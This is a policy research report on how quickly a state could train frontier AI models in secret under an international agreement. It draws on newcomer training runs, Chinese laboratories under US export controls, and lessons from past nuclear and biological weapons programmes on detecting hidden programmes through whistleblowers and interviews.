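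But a first attempt can go better than OPT did. An open research collaboration trained a model of almost the same size in the same year, and *BLOOM* (2022) reports one or two chip failures a week and a single loss spike, from which the model quickly recovered.

Arcee AI, a small American company, is the best recent example of a newcomer. It had mostly adapted other developers' models, using 64 H100s, and had pre-trained only one of its own, with 4.5 billion parameters. In January 2026 it finished Trinity Large, which has 400 billion parameters and uses 13 billion of them per token. Training on 17 trillion tokens took about 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Interconnects' *Arcee AI goes all in on open models* quotes the company as saying it spent six months and $20 million, including salaries and data, on four models.

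Arcee spent some of that money on training two smaller models first, largely to find problems before the big run. These took about 18% as much computation as Trinity Large. The early attempts at the large model still failed. *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (Sirovatka, Jaghouar and colleagues, 2026) describes how the router sent tokens to the network's experts more and more unevenly until some experts collapsed. Lowering the learning rate and two other remedies only postponed the collapse. Short of time, the team made six changes at once, and the final run had no loss spikes.

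Sirovatka and colleagues never found out which of the six changes had worked. One had no effect at first because a bug had set its strength to zero. Arcee has a good model and a working recipe but does not know quite why the recipe works, which could cause trouble if the company changes the design.

Inexperience may also have slowed it down. The table gives a rough MFU for each run, based on the total chip time its developers reported.

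| Model | Team | Training run (FLOP) | MFU |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | Experienced | 3.3 × 10^24 | 35% |
| Apertus 70B | First run of this size | 6.5 × 10^24 | 31% |
| Trinity Large | First run of this size | 1.3 × 10^24 | 10% |

The comparison is unfair to Arcee in some ways. Trinity Large uses a very small part of its network for each token, which makes high efficiency difficult, and it was among the first large runs on a new type of Nvidia chip. DeepSeek also did much of its arithmetic in a faster number format. However, the Arcee engineers' slides, *Trinity Large & torchtitan* (2026), report that a software upgrade reduced their speed by 10%.

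The newcomers also had help from people not counted in their staff numbers. VentureBeat's *Arcee's U.S.-made, open source Trinity Large and 10T-checkpoint offer rare look* describes Arcee as a team of 30. But another company ran the cluster, and the credits list 30 people from a third company, which prepared all the pre-training data. Suppliers helped the Swiss team track down a network fault, and Coles and colleagues include staff from Nvidia and the computer maker HPE. A covert programme would be unlikely to get Nvidia's help with faults in chips it isn't supposed to have.

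### How the know-how travels

Tacit knowledge spreads most easily when the people who have it move. Two of the people who wrote Meta's paper on 100,000 chips already list other AI companies as their employers. One experienced engineer can tell a new team which warnings to ignore, which would be tedious to learn from a manual. Lohn (2026) testified to a commission of the United States Congress, in *Chinese Acquisition of AI Technology*, that China has used both rewards and coercion to attract AI researchers.

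Open reports provide much of the rest. Arcee spent about two months choosing its design, mainly from published papers, and adopted a new optimiser because Moonshot had already trained Kimi K2 with it. The K2-Horizon release goes further and includes 380 checkpoints, the logs of 58 training runs and the training software. Four of its models followed almost the same loss curve after the team adjusted for their different final losses. A newcomer could compare its own run with such a curve and notice early if something was wrong.

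Judgement is harder to learn from logs. When K2-Horizon's automatic system repeatedly restarts from the same checkpoint, the team deliberately leaves it to an engineer to decide how far to go back. A reader of the logs can see what the engineer chose, but can't tell whether the same choice would work in another run. *Reversible Foundations* (2026) also warns that the most dangerous failures go unnoticed because they produce a plausible checkpoint or a plausible loss.

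A state might also steal what it can't learn openly. Lohn, who studies AI and cybersecurity at Georgetown University, treats a model's weights, the know-how for training and the chips as separate targets. He argues that stolen designs are not enough to build an extreme ultraviolet lithography machine, which prints the most advanced chips, because keeping one running takes decades of experience held by teams of engineers. He doesn't apply this argument to model weights, but a weaker version holds for them. A thief with ordinary engineering skills can run a stolen model at once, but the weights don't show how the developer rescued a failing training run, which the thief would need to know to train a successor.

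Lohn also expects know-how to become easier to steal. As companies reorganise their work around AI agents, they write down knowledge that used to be only in their employees' heads. A spy who copied a laboratory's internal agent instructions and incident records might get much of the know-how that previously required hiring its staff.

### Whether experience is a lasting barrier

Those who see experience as a lasting barrier can point to DeepSeek, whose excellent engineers struggled with V4 and reportedly failed to train a model on Huawei's chips in 2025. The public record also makes newcomers look more successful than they are, because teams seldom publish reports on failed runs. Arcee and the Swiss team may be among the few that succeeded.

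The runs on record support the opposite claim, that published recipes have cut the time a new team needs to months, but only at smaller scales. Arcee needed six months, and the Swiss team began training in early 2025 and released its model that September. None of these newcomers' runs reached 10^25 FLOP or used more than 4,096 chips. They are strong evidence that a competent new team can train a model of that size, but almost none that it could manage a run of 10^26 FLOP on 100,000 chips.

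The first kind of evidence is the relevant one for a small covert programme, because a thousand H100s could not perform much more than 10^25 FLOP in a year. A state without frontier laboratories might need six months to a year to get a first sound run going on Nvidia chips, a little longer than Arcee took, because it would have no outside partners. Rehearsals would probably use about a fifth as much computation as the final run, and failed starts would add to that. These are rough judgements. The earlier estimate of one to two years for reliable pre-training on domestic chips already includes this learning.

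A state with frontier laboratories would lose little time at this size. With tens of thousands of hidden chips, however, a newcomer would face problems that only a few companies have solved. Two years, the time between OPT and Llama 3, seems a more reasonable estimate of the delay.

### Learning on few chips and keeping the skill

A programme with a thousand chips would get plenty of practice with ordinary failures. In a 29-day run, it would have about 14 interruptions at the Llama 3 rate, or 88 if one occurred every 7.9 hours. It could also practise on models that take days to train. Small models can be unstable enough to learn from, as the trouble with K2-Horizon's 7-billion-parameter model shows, although the two smallest models in that family needed only four rollbacks between them.

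Other faults are so rare that a small programme may never encounter them. Meta found silent corruption or similar numerical faults in seven of roughly 4,000 servers. A thousand chips fill only 125 servers, so a programme of that size would have about a one-in-five chance of owning even one affected server. Its staff would probably never learn to find such faults, but they would seldom need to. This inexperience would matter if the state later added many more chips.

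No one seems to have published a measurement of how quickly these skills fade when large runs stop. Some of them lose value anyway as hardware and software change, because much of what the Swiss team learned concerns particular versions of drivers and network software. A covert programme that keeps the same chips and software for years would lose less in this way than a company that regularly replaces its hardware.

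Turnover is probably the greater danger. If a programme has ten people who have trained large models and loses 10% of them each year, six remain after five years, and the group must have trained replacements by then. The agreement might make this easier, since the draft that permits monitored runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would let a state legally train models as large as Arcee's two rehearsals. Engineers could practise on those before joining the covert programme. A stricter ban would end that legal practice, but states would still have supercomputing centres, where the staff who prepared the Swiss machine for Apertus had gained most of their experience.

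## Calibrating against Chinese laboratories and other developers short of compute

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China, leaving capable research teams with fewer chips than they wanted. These restrictions are the nearest thing to a natural experiment on what people, data and software can achieve when chips are scarce. The experiment is imperfect because Chinese laboratories have continued to get foreign chips by other routes, and some have also been short of money.

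### The restrictions from 2022 to 2026

The first controls covered chips that combined high speed with fast links to other chips. Nvidia responded with the H800, a version of the H100 that does the arithmetic of training just as fast but exchanges data with other chips more slowly. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, wrote in April 2025 that the H800 was on sale for nearly seven months before the United States blocked it.

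Nvidia also sold China the H20, which is slow at training but about 20% faster than an H100 at running finished models. The H20 became more valuable as developers turned to reinforcement learning, in which models generate a lot of text. By April 2025 China had roughly a million H20s, and ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered about 1.3 million more. The American government then told Nvidia that these exports broke its rules on supercomputers.

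Other rules targeted China's own chip production but often came late. Plans to control high-bandwidth memory leaked almost six months before the rule took effect in December 2024, and Huawei stockpiled a year's supply. Huawei also used shell companies to obtain more than two million dies, the pieces of silicon that do a chip's computing, from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC. IFP was arguing for stricter controls, so it had reason to emphasise such failures.

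The policy tightened and then loosened in 2025. In January the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system, and in May the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce it. Later that year the government let Nvidia resume H20 sales, and in December President Trump said that approved Chinese customers could buy the stronger H200.

Chinese companies could also rent American chips in other countries, but a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 restricts this. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), exporters need a licence if they know that their chips will go into a data centre that provides companies headquartered in China with more than a set amount of computing power. *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* (Cornelißen, 2026) puts the threshold at about 750 H100s, or 330 of Nvidia's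 newer B200s.

The rule counts linked data centres as one. Data centres already above the limit have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence. The rule also requires licences for most exports of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand. BIS (2026), the bureau that runs American export controls, says the rule should stop companies from getting round the limits on chip shipments by using the chips remotely.

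The rule still lets a data centre provide its Chinese customers with the computing power of 750 H100s without a licence. At 40% of their peak speed, these chips complete about 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP in a year, which is nearly enough to pre-train DeepSeek's V4-Pro. A laboratory that needs results in two months, or wants to run many experiments at once, would need far more chips.

### What DeepSeek built

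DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, is the best-known model to come out of the compute shortage. *Challenges and Applications of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens in 2.788 million H800 hours, for $5 million to $6 million. Training on a thousand H800s would have taken 116 days.

That total is a good guide to the computation needed to repeat V3, but DeepSeek excluded the earlier research and experiments that went into developing it. If these took nine times as much computation as the final run, as in the estimate for OpenAI in 2024, the whole project would have taken about 28 million chip-hours, or more than three years on a thousand chips. DeepSeek's true ratio is unknown.

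DeepSeek released V4 in April 2026. *DeepSeek-V4* reports that the larger model has 49 billion active parameters and was trained on 33 trillion tokens, which implies about 10^25 FLOP, three times as much as V3. If DeepSeek had matched the fourfold yearly growth that others estimate for pre-training compute, it would have used about six times as much as for V3. The larger V4 model was still within about a factor of ten of many frontier models, since most of Anthropic's 2026 models took less than 10^26 FLOP.

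The smaller model, V4-Flash, took about 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP to train, less than V3. Its pre-trained version beat the pre-trained V3.2, a later member of the V3 family, in most of DeepSeek's own tests, but did worse on some mathematics and coding tests. So better methods and data made up for some of the missing compute.

Shortages of money and staff, as well as chips, held up V4's development. ChinaTalk's *DeepSeek V4* (2026), a newsletter article that draws on Chinese press reports, says that DeepSeek postponed work on generating images and other media because it lacked computing power and cash. It also lost important staff to Tencent, ByteDance, Xiaomi and other companies. In 2024 its chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, had said that "money has never been the problem for us", but by April 2026 DeepSeek was seeking outside investors to pay for larger models and keep its staff.

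DeepSeek also faced more pressure than its rivals to prove that Chinese chips could train a frontier model. According to ChinaTalk, this pressure probably led to the failed training run of 2025 and delayed V4 by months, while other laboratories relied on smuggled Nvidia chips and foreign data centres. An analyst who attributes all of V4's lag to a lack of compute would therefore overestimate the effect of the shortage.

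### How far behind the Chinese models are

DeepSeek estimates that V4-Pro trails the best models by three to six months, but the estimate covers only reasoning tests. On those tests, V4-Pro at its highest effort setting did better than GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.0 Pro, and slightly worse than the newer GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

The American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation found a longer lag. CAISI (2026) tested V4-Pro on nine benchmarks in hacking, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. It then combined the scores with a method that psychologists developed for comparing students who have taken different exams. The probability that a model solves a task is

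p = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(δ − θ))

where θ (theta) is the model's ability and δ (delta) is the task's difficulty. When the two are equal, the model succeeds half the time. A computer finds the values of θ and δ that best fit all the results, with each of the five subjects counting equally. V4-Pro's ability came out close to that of GPT-5, which OpenAI had released about eight months earlier.

The scores on particular tests show where V4-Pro was weak.

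| Test | V4-Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (OTIS-AIME-2025) | 97% | 92% | 100% |
| Science questions (GPQA-Diamond) | 90% | 91% | 96% |
| Public coding test (SWE-bench Verified) | 74% | 79% | 81% |
| Unpublished coding test (PortBench) | 44% | 60% | 78% |
| Hacking challenges (CTF-Archive-Diamond) | 32% | 46% | 71% |

GPT-5.5 scored 460 points higher than V4-Pro on CAISI's combined scale, where each additional 200 points triples the odds of solving a task. If V4-Pro solves a task half the time, GPT-5.5 should therefore solve it about 93% of the time.

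Most estimates of the lag from later in 2026 are shorter. They compare open-weight models with closed ones, but the leading open-weight models are Chinese. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) uses METR's data on the length of tasks that models can complete to estimate a lag of 4.4 months. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), which covers only hacking, says the lag was six to ten months through most of 2025, had fallen to four to seven months by July 2026, and has stayed about the same since.

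*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures an open-weight model's lag as the time since a public closed model first reached its score on the Artificial Analysis Progress Index. The lag was 64 days when Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November.

| Estimate | What it compares | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, April 2026 | V4-Pro on reasoning tests | 3 to 6 months |
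| CAISI, May 2026 | V4-Pro in five subjects | about 8 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Best open-weight models on hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Mozilla, September 2026 | Open-weight models, by length of task | 4.4 months |
| Raschka, 4 November 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro on a general index | 64 days |
| Raschka, 3 December 2026 | The same model and index | 93 days |

### Why the estimates differ

The choice of tests matters most. CAISI calculated that on the benchmarks DeepSeek chose to report, V4-Pro looked about as capable as American models released only two months earlier. CAISI committed to its own tests before it saw the results, and two of them use tasks DeepSeek could not have trained on, so its estimate is the more trustworthy guide to V4-Pro's general ability. But CAISI belongs to the same government department as BIS, and it ran every model with the same simple agent software, which may not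 have suited them all equally.

The lag also depends on the subject. By Raschka's measure, Kimi K3 was 95 days behind in July 2026. That month, the British and American government testers UK AISI and CAISI published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reports that K3 scored 32.2%, while the top American models averaged 76.2%. An analyst worried about cyberattacks should therefore use a lag measured on hacking tests.

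Some of the variation comes only from the date of measurement. Kimi K3.1 Pro stayed the same for 29 days, so its lag grew from 64 to 93 days. A laboratory that releases a model every six months, each 64 days behind at release, will be about eight months behind just before the next release and about five months behind on average.

Raschka counts from the day a closed model became public, but American companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. Moonshot also announced K3.1 Pro 12 days before it released the weights, and counting to the announcement would shorten the lag. The first effect is probably larger, so the lag behind the companies' best internal models is probably longer than 64 days.

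Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) object in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* to measuring all models with one fixed set of benchmarks, because each benchmark suits the models of its own time. They point out that nobody used DeepSeek-R1 for economically valuable work, whereas GLM 5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, and Kimi K3 can do much of the coding that customers buy from Anthropic. Yet by Raschka's measure R1 was 130 days behind at release, a lag not much longer than K3's. Models with similar lags can therefore differ greatly in what a state could do with them.

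### Catching up with a fraction of the chips

China has received roughly a seventh as much AI computing power as the United States since 2022. If Chinese laboratories had a seventh of the research compute and, generously, as many researchers as American ones, they would progress at 41% of the American rate under Greenblatt's formula. They would fall another seven months behind each year.

This would not change much if people and chips were far easier to substitute for each other. With equal weights and an elasticity of 2.58, the higher of Whitfill and Wu's two main estimates, the Chinese rate rises to 49% and the gap still grows by six months a year. If researchers working in parallel duplicate much of each other's work, the gap grows more slowly, but it still grows.

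The measured gap did not grow, and it shrank on hacking. This is partly because Chinese companies used chips in foreign data centres, which a count of chips inside China leaves out. They also copied, by reading American papers, building on each other's open models and training on the answers of stronger models.

This makes the Chinese record a poor test of the elasticity of substitution. It shows that talented followers can stay close to the leaders with far fewer chips while ideas and models circulate freely, but it gives little evidence on whether extra researchers can replace experiments in a team that has to make its own discoveries.

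Kimi K3.1 Pro illustrates how a follower may be able to gain ground without the expense of pre-training a new model. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) describes it as a version of K3 with further post-training. Moonshot released the two sets of weights 100 days apart, and in that time cut its lag at release from 95 days to 64. Those gains probably depended heavily on good post-training data, including other models' answers, which became harder to get soon afterwards.

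### The squeeze of November 2026

In November 2026 the new rule threatened access to rented chips just as OpenAI and Anthropic were making their models harder to distil. *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation* (Constantin, 2026) summarises Reuters' reporting on two companies, which relies on unnamed insiders.

Z.ai had planned to release GLM-5.5, with about 3 trillion parameters, in November, but missed that date. One source partly blamed the safeguards against distillation, and one said the new rule could push the release into early 2027 or later. Cornelißen, citing the German news site heise, reports that Z.ai was now aiming for the end of the year. In the meantime, Z.ai released a smaller update, GLM-5.4.

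Moonshot depends more on foreign data centres. According to Cornelißen, Nvidia chips abroad were decisive in developing Kimi K3. If Moonshot lost all access to them, the time between its major models could grow from six months to a year or more, and Kimi K4 would not appear until about the middle of 2027. Moonshot has looked for chips to rent in Europe and plans to approach Chinese chipmakers. It has also started to distil Google's and Meta's models, because the safeguards at OpenAI and Anthropic had slowed its work.

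The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026) also lists DeepSeek among the companies with stalled models. Lim's *The great game of squeezing AI compute access has intensified* (2026) describes new limits that DeepSeek placed on free users of its chatbot, including a daily cap and an end to very long conversations. DeepSeek was evidently short of chips for serving users, but that does not show how much its research suffered.

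The experts quoted in Deccan Chronicle's *US Chip Curbs Threaten to Derail China’s AI Labs* (2026) expect the controls to hurt in the short term and to strengthen China's efforts to make its own chips. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat*, suggests that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind. That is close to the gap CAISI had already measured in May, so by some measures even severe restrictions would only restore the earlier gap.

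### Why these delays do not isolate the effect of compute

The new rule is unlikely to have caused GLM-5.5 to miss its November target. It gave existing services 90 days and took effect on 19 November, when Z.ai should already have finished most of the training for a model due that month. Safeguards against distillation are a better explanation for the delay so far, but large models are often late for other reasons, as V4 was.

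The forecast of a year-long gap for Moonshot assumes that it loses all foreign compute. Nobody will know before 2027 whether it does, because foreign data centres may get licences and the government could change the rule after the public comment period ends in January.

The two restrictions also interact. Imitating a stronger model's answers usually takes much less computation than discovering them through reinforcement learning, so a laboratory short of chips has more reason to distil. If it loses access to the stronger model, it needs more chips to reach the same result. Losing both chips and model access could therefore delay a laboratory by more than the two separate delays added together.

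Comparing Z.ai with Moonshot might eventually separate the effect of losing rented compute from that of losing American models' answers. Z.ai has partly switched on its own data centre with Chinese chips, so it should suffer less from the loss of rented compute. If both companies lose equal access to American models but Moonshot falls much further behind, compute is the more likely cause. If both slow down by the same amount, the loss of the models' answers becomes a more plausible cause. The test would be imperfect because Z.ai has to adapt its software to the Chinese chips, while Moonshot can keep using Nvidia's.

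DeepSeek could provide a third case. Anthropic attributed far fewer exchanges with Claude to DeepSeek than to Moonshot, so the new safeguards should affect DeepSeek less. A long delay to its next model would be better evidence of a compute shortage, unless the delay came from another difficult move to Huawei's chips.

### Europe, Amazon and small developers

European companies have also had little compute, but not because of export controls. *Europe and the Geopolitics of AGI* (Negele, Juijn and colleagues, 2025) puts them 6 to 12 months behind the frontier. It reports that Europe hosts only 5% of the world's AI computing infrastructure, attracts a small share of AI funding and employs few of the top researchers. European companies also pay more for electricity than American ones and face tighter rules on data.

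In late 2025 European companies were thus about as far behind as Chinese ones, or further, although they could legally buy the best chips. More money would have bought them more compute, but would not by itself have produced experienced researchers. The 5% also includes data centres that belong to American companies, so European developers may control less than that.

Compute was clearly not the main limit on the Swiss model Apertus. It used about twice as much training compute as DeepSeek-V3 and came out nine months later, but scores well below V3 on common benchmarks. Its developers had less experience, used a less efficient design and respected website owners' requests not to use their text. A covert programme would probably ignore such requests, but it might share the other two weaknesses.

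Having plenty of chips does not guarantee a model at the frontier. Amazon had enough chips and money, but its open-weight model Ergo was 175 days behind the frontier when it came out on 1 December 2026, nearly three times as far behind as Kimi K3.1 Pro had been. This isn't a direct comparison of the two research teams, because Amazon may have had other aims or kept a stronger model to itself.

Arcee, the small American company that built Trinity Large, could buy any chip on the market but was short of money. Trinity Large used about an eighth as much training compute as V4-Pro, so Arcee is a better guide to what a small, inexperienced covert team could build than to what a large state could.

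These cases suggest that chip counts predict capability poorly among developers whose compute is within a factor of ten of each other. Good researchers and access to other people's models can outweigh a severalfold difference in compute. None of these cases tests whether they can also outweigh a hundredfold difference.

### What a covert programme would lose, and what a state could add

Chinese laboratories have had several advantages that a covert programme would lack or have only in part.

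| | Chinese laboratories | Covert programme |
|---|---|---|
| Exchange of ideas | Staff read papers, release models and get help and criticism from outsiders | Staff can read what is still public but cannot discuss their own work |
| Foreign chips | H800s, H20s, rented chips and, reportedly, smuggled ones | A hidden stock that is difficult to enlarge or repair |
| Foreign models | Open-weight models and millions of answers from closed ones | Open-weight models, and closed ones only at the risk of discovery |
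| Customers | Revenue, feedback and records of use, but many chips tied up in serving them | No revenue or feedback, but every chip free for research |

The loss of exchange would hurt more with time if a research ban left the programme's staff with few new publications to copy.

A state could make better use of its people than competing companies do. If a government took one in five of the 544 people credited on DeepSeek-V3, Qwen3 and Kimi K2, it would have about 110 people who between them had worked on three strong models and could compare what each company kept secret. The government could also combine the companies' datasets and practice tasks, pre-train one model instead of several, and stop rivals from hiring its best staff.

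State direction can also do harm. Political pressure to use Chinese chips appears to have delayed DeepSeek by months, while other laboratories could choose whatever hardware worked. A government might make similar mistakes in a secret programme, where outsiders could not point them out.

### In which direction the evidence misleads

A covert programme trying to keep pace with a moving frontier would be weaker than the Chinese record suggests. Chinese laboratories' lag of roughly two to eight months reflects borrowed ideas, borrowed models and foreign chips as well as their own ability. The best-known laboratories are also the most successful of many Chinese developers, whereas a covert programme gets only one attempt.

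Their shortage was also much milder than a hidden programme's would be. If inspectors found 98.5% of China's chips, a hidden programme would have about a 67th of the compute that the whole Chinese industry has now. The industry divides its chips among many companies and uses a lot of them to serve customers, so the programme's disadvantage against a single laboratory would be smaller, but it could still easily be tenfold.

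In some ways, the comparison understates what a secret programme could do. DeepSeek had to look for investors, lost staff to competitors and shared its chips with millions of users, and a state could avoid all three problems. The Chinese laboratories were also chasing companies that kept improving. If an agreement stopped those companies, even a slow programme would eventually catch up. At 41% of the leaders' earlier rate, for example, it would make up eight months of progress in about 20 months.

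The evidence is most reliable for a state that repeats a published recipe. V3's 2.788 million chip hours are a reasonable estimate of what an experienced team would need to train a similar model on Nvidia chips, and newer methods should reduce that figure. If a programme tries to match an advancing frontier, an analyst should treat the Chinese laboratories' lag as close to the best case. The analyst should expect a considerably longer lag if the state has few hidden chips or no new research to copy.

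## Watching researchers as a way to detect a secret programme

Inspectors who miss a state's hidden chips may still detect a secret programme by watching the state's AI researchers. Few people can do frontier work, and those who join a covert programme might change employer without explanation, stop publishing or eventually tell someone about it. An analyst needs to know how likely such evidence is to appear, and what to conclude if it doesn't.

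### The methods and what they need from the state

Scher catalogues 28 ways of verifying limits on AI research. Eight of them target covert projects, and most of the others apply to laboratories and chips that a state has declared. Scher expects whistleblowers and intelligence gathering to work best against covert projects. Baker and colleagues treat whistleblower programmes, interviews and national intelligence as separate layers of verification, which all rely on how hard it is for a large group of people to keep a secret. None of the three needs new technology, and Scher and Thiergart think governments could set up whistleblower programmes and interviews within a year.

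A whistleblower programme gives insiders a safe way to report a violation and a reason to do it. Scher models the reward on the scheme run by the SEC, the American financial regulator, which pays informants 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) describes a case in which three people received $83 million for revealing that the bank Merrill Lynch had misused its customers' money. A broken AI treaty would not normally produce a fine to share, so governments would have to pay for the rewards themselves. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues obliges its parties to offer asylum to whistleblowers and their families and to help them travel safely. It leaves out cash rewards, which some governments might see as paying citizens to betray their country.

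Getting a message out may be harder than finding someone willing to send it. Baker and colleagues point out that encrypted internet services don't protect a person whose computer the state has tampered with, or whose desk is under a camera. They propose that relevant employees regularly visit a building the inspectors control, and that all visits last the same amount of time, so that the state can't tell who reported something. Employees could also use these visits to check the state's declarations against what they know. Someone who has never heard of a secret project may still notice that a declaration leaves out a former colleague.

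This works only for people the state sends. The state is very unlikely to send members of a covert programme, though it might have to send people who used to work with them. Baker and colleagues suggest comparing the list of visitors with publications, social media and the usual size of such teams.

In interviews, inspectors look for what people reveal unintentionally, such as contradictions between two accounts of the same year. Under the draft agreement, American and Chinese officials would question people who once did research that is now restricted, or who work in neighbouring fields. The researcher's home state could watch the interview to guard against misconduct by the interviewers. Scher and Thiergart propose holding interviews in neutral places, with guarantees of privacy and safety. The two designs conflict because an official sent to protect a researcher can also intimidate them.

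National intelligence services don't need the state's permission to intercept communications, recruit informants or search financial records for unexplained hiring or chip rentals. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023) explains that international inspectors already depend on these services, which volunteer tips about possible secret nuclear sites for the inspectors to investigate. Scher also suggests sting operations, in which officials pose as recruiters for an illegal project and see who accepts. These might also make researchers wary of genuine offers from such projects, but a foreign government would find them very hard to run inside a rival state.

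Analysts can use some public information to record where known researchers work, what they publish and with whom, and look for unexplained changes. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, systematically reads scientific literature for this purpose. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Signals in the Noise* describes a two-year pilot project that used public data to look for the front companies and forged documents behind secret nuclear trade. Many AI engineers publish little, so to track them analysts would need employment records, which the state holds.

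Resident auditors and staff attestations cover only declared organisations. The United States has kept full-time inspectors at every nuclear power plant since 1978, and Scher imagines similar auditors inside AI companies. An attestation would be a statement, signed by five or more employees from different divisions, that no banned research is under way. Scher considers this cheap but useless against a highly competent violator. Auditors could still help to detect a secret site, because an auditor in a legal laboratory would probably notice if several of its pre-training researchers left in the same month.

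| Method | What the state must allow | What works without its help |
|---|---|---|
| Whistleblower channels | Regular private meetings, no retaliation | Anonymous reports, rewards, asylum for anyone who gets out |
| Interviews | Access to named people, preferably abroad | Conversations with emigrants and travellers |
| National intelligence | Nothing, though a treaty can forbid interference | Nearly all of it |
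| Publications and careers | Access to employment records | Papers, patents, public profiles |
| Resident auditors | Permanent access to declared laboratories | Nothing |
| Staff attestations | Laws that punish false statements | Nothing |

A state with something to hide has a reason to refuse whatever it can. Baker and colleagues reply that other parties could treat a refusal as a sign of a violation, as they do in nuclear non-proliferation. This works if the agreement explicitly requires cooperation. Without such a clause, a state can refuse on grounds of privacy or commercial secrecy, as honest states often would.

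### How earlier secrets came out

In 1942 Georgy Flerov, a young Soviet physicist serving in the Red Army, searched foreign journals for papers on nuclear fission and found that they had stopped appearing. According to the Linda Hall Library, he wrote to Stalin that the Germans and the Anglo-Americans must both be working on a fission bomb, and that the Soviet Union needed its own programme.

Flerov's inference from the missing papers was clever and correct, but the Soviet government already had better evidence from its spies. They had reported the British and American effort soon after Germany invaded in June 1941, according to Högselius and Klüppelberg's *Bomb Geographies*. Scientific Russia's *В 1913 году родился русский физик Георгий Флёров* adds that the army released Flerov from the front in 1943, once intelligence had confirmed the Western project.

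Flerov could notice the gap because physicists had been publishing freely on fission until then. AI companies already keep many of their methods secret, and a research ban would stop nearly everyone from publishing. A member of a covert programme would then look like any other researcher obeying the ban. An agreement that keeps research public, as in *AI 2040*, would make a sudden silence much easier to notice.

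The Manhattan Project, the secret American atomic bomb programme that Flerov had guessed at, employed nearly 129,000 people at its peak, and AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* says that the FBI checked the background of each of them. Most of the public didn't know about the project until 1945. But National Academies' *Clandestine Stocks and Production of Nuclear Weapons and Nuclear-Explosive Materials*, an American study of how to find hidden nuclear weapons, says that people connected with the programme gave the Soviet Union its outlines and many technical details. A rival government can therefore know about a programme long before the public does, and the state running it can never be certain that no rival has discovered it.

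The Soviet biological weapons programme is a more worrying precedent. The Soviet Union joined the treaty banning such weapons in the 1970s and, around the same time, set up Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian organisation that came to employ tens of thousands of people. Western governments were suspicious, especially after an anthrax outbreak in Sverdlovsk in 1979, but they learned how large the programme was only in 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of one of its institutes, defected to Britain. By then it had lasted about 15 years, with far more staff than a covert AI programme would need. But the secret was easier to keep because the treaty had no inspectors, the staff could rarely travel, and medical research gave them a plausible explanation for their work. An AI agreement could provide for inspectors, but it might not change the other two conditions.

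Iraq shows how little an interview may prove. In November 2002 the United Nations Security Council gave inspectors the right to question Iraqi weapons scientists in private, and to take them and their families abroad for the interviews. Many scientists insisted on having an official or a tape recorder in the room. Hans Blix, who led the inspectors, reported in March 2003 that only 10 of the 38 people asked had accepted a private interview on the inspectors' terms. After the invasion that month, American investigators found no stockpiles of banned weapons, so the scientists who denied that Iraq had them had been telling the truth. Their denials had convinced few of the governments that suspected Iraq, because frightened scientists would have said the same thing if the weapons had existed.

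Interviews were far more useful in South Africa, which had decided to give up its weapons. The National Academies report that the government gave the IAEA a full history of the programme and a list of the people who had worked on it, and let inspectors question former managers and workers. The inspectors also recalculated the daily output of the country's enrichment plant from its records, and concluded that the declared quantity of highly enriched uranium was right to within 25 kilograms, or about 5%. They could check what people told them against documents and physical measurements. Inspectors interviewing AI researchers could compare answers with computer logs from declared clusters, but they would have no records from hidden ones.

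A right to question people also helps only if states use it. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets inspectors interview staff at the facilities they visit. It also lets any member demand a short-notice inspection anywhere in another member's territory, which that member cannot refuse. Scher notes that no member has ever demanded one.

Much of what outsiders know about secret weapons programmes came from people who decided to talk. Mordechai Vanunu, a technician, described Israel's undeclared nuclear work in public, and senior officials defected even from Iraq and North Korea. The National Academies call such human sources the surest way to find a hidden store of weapons. Governments have also made it easier for experts to leave. Scher and colleagues cite an American law from 1949 that admitted up to 100 defectors a year with their families, and another from 1992 that offered up to 750 visas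 to scientists from the former Soviet Union.

The International Science and Technology Center, which found peaceful work for Soviet weapons scientists, has been cited as a precedent for keeping track of where researchers are employed. It is hard to judge how well the scheme worked, because nobody knows how many of the scientists would otherwise have sold their skills, but it kept foreign governments in touch with people they might have lost track of. A similar scheme for AI researchers would also help analysts decide whom to ask about, since anyone who turned down a well-paid legal job and had no visible employer would stand out.

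### The chance that somebody talks

Suppose each member of a covert programme has the same small chance, p, of exposing it in any year, and that no member's behaviour affects another's. With N members, the chance that at least one of them exposes it within t years is

1 − (1 − p)^(N × t)

If p is 0.1%, a programme with 500 members has a 78% chance of exposure within three years, and one with 100 members has a 26% chance. The count should include more than researchers. Baker and colleagues list officials, data centre builders and operators, security guards, suppliers and finance staff among those who would know something about a hidden cluster. A programme with 300 researchers and engineers could easily have 500 people who know enough to report it.

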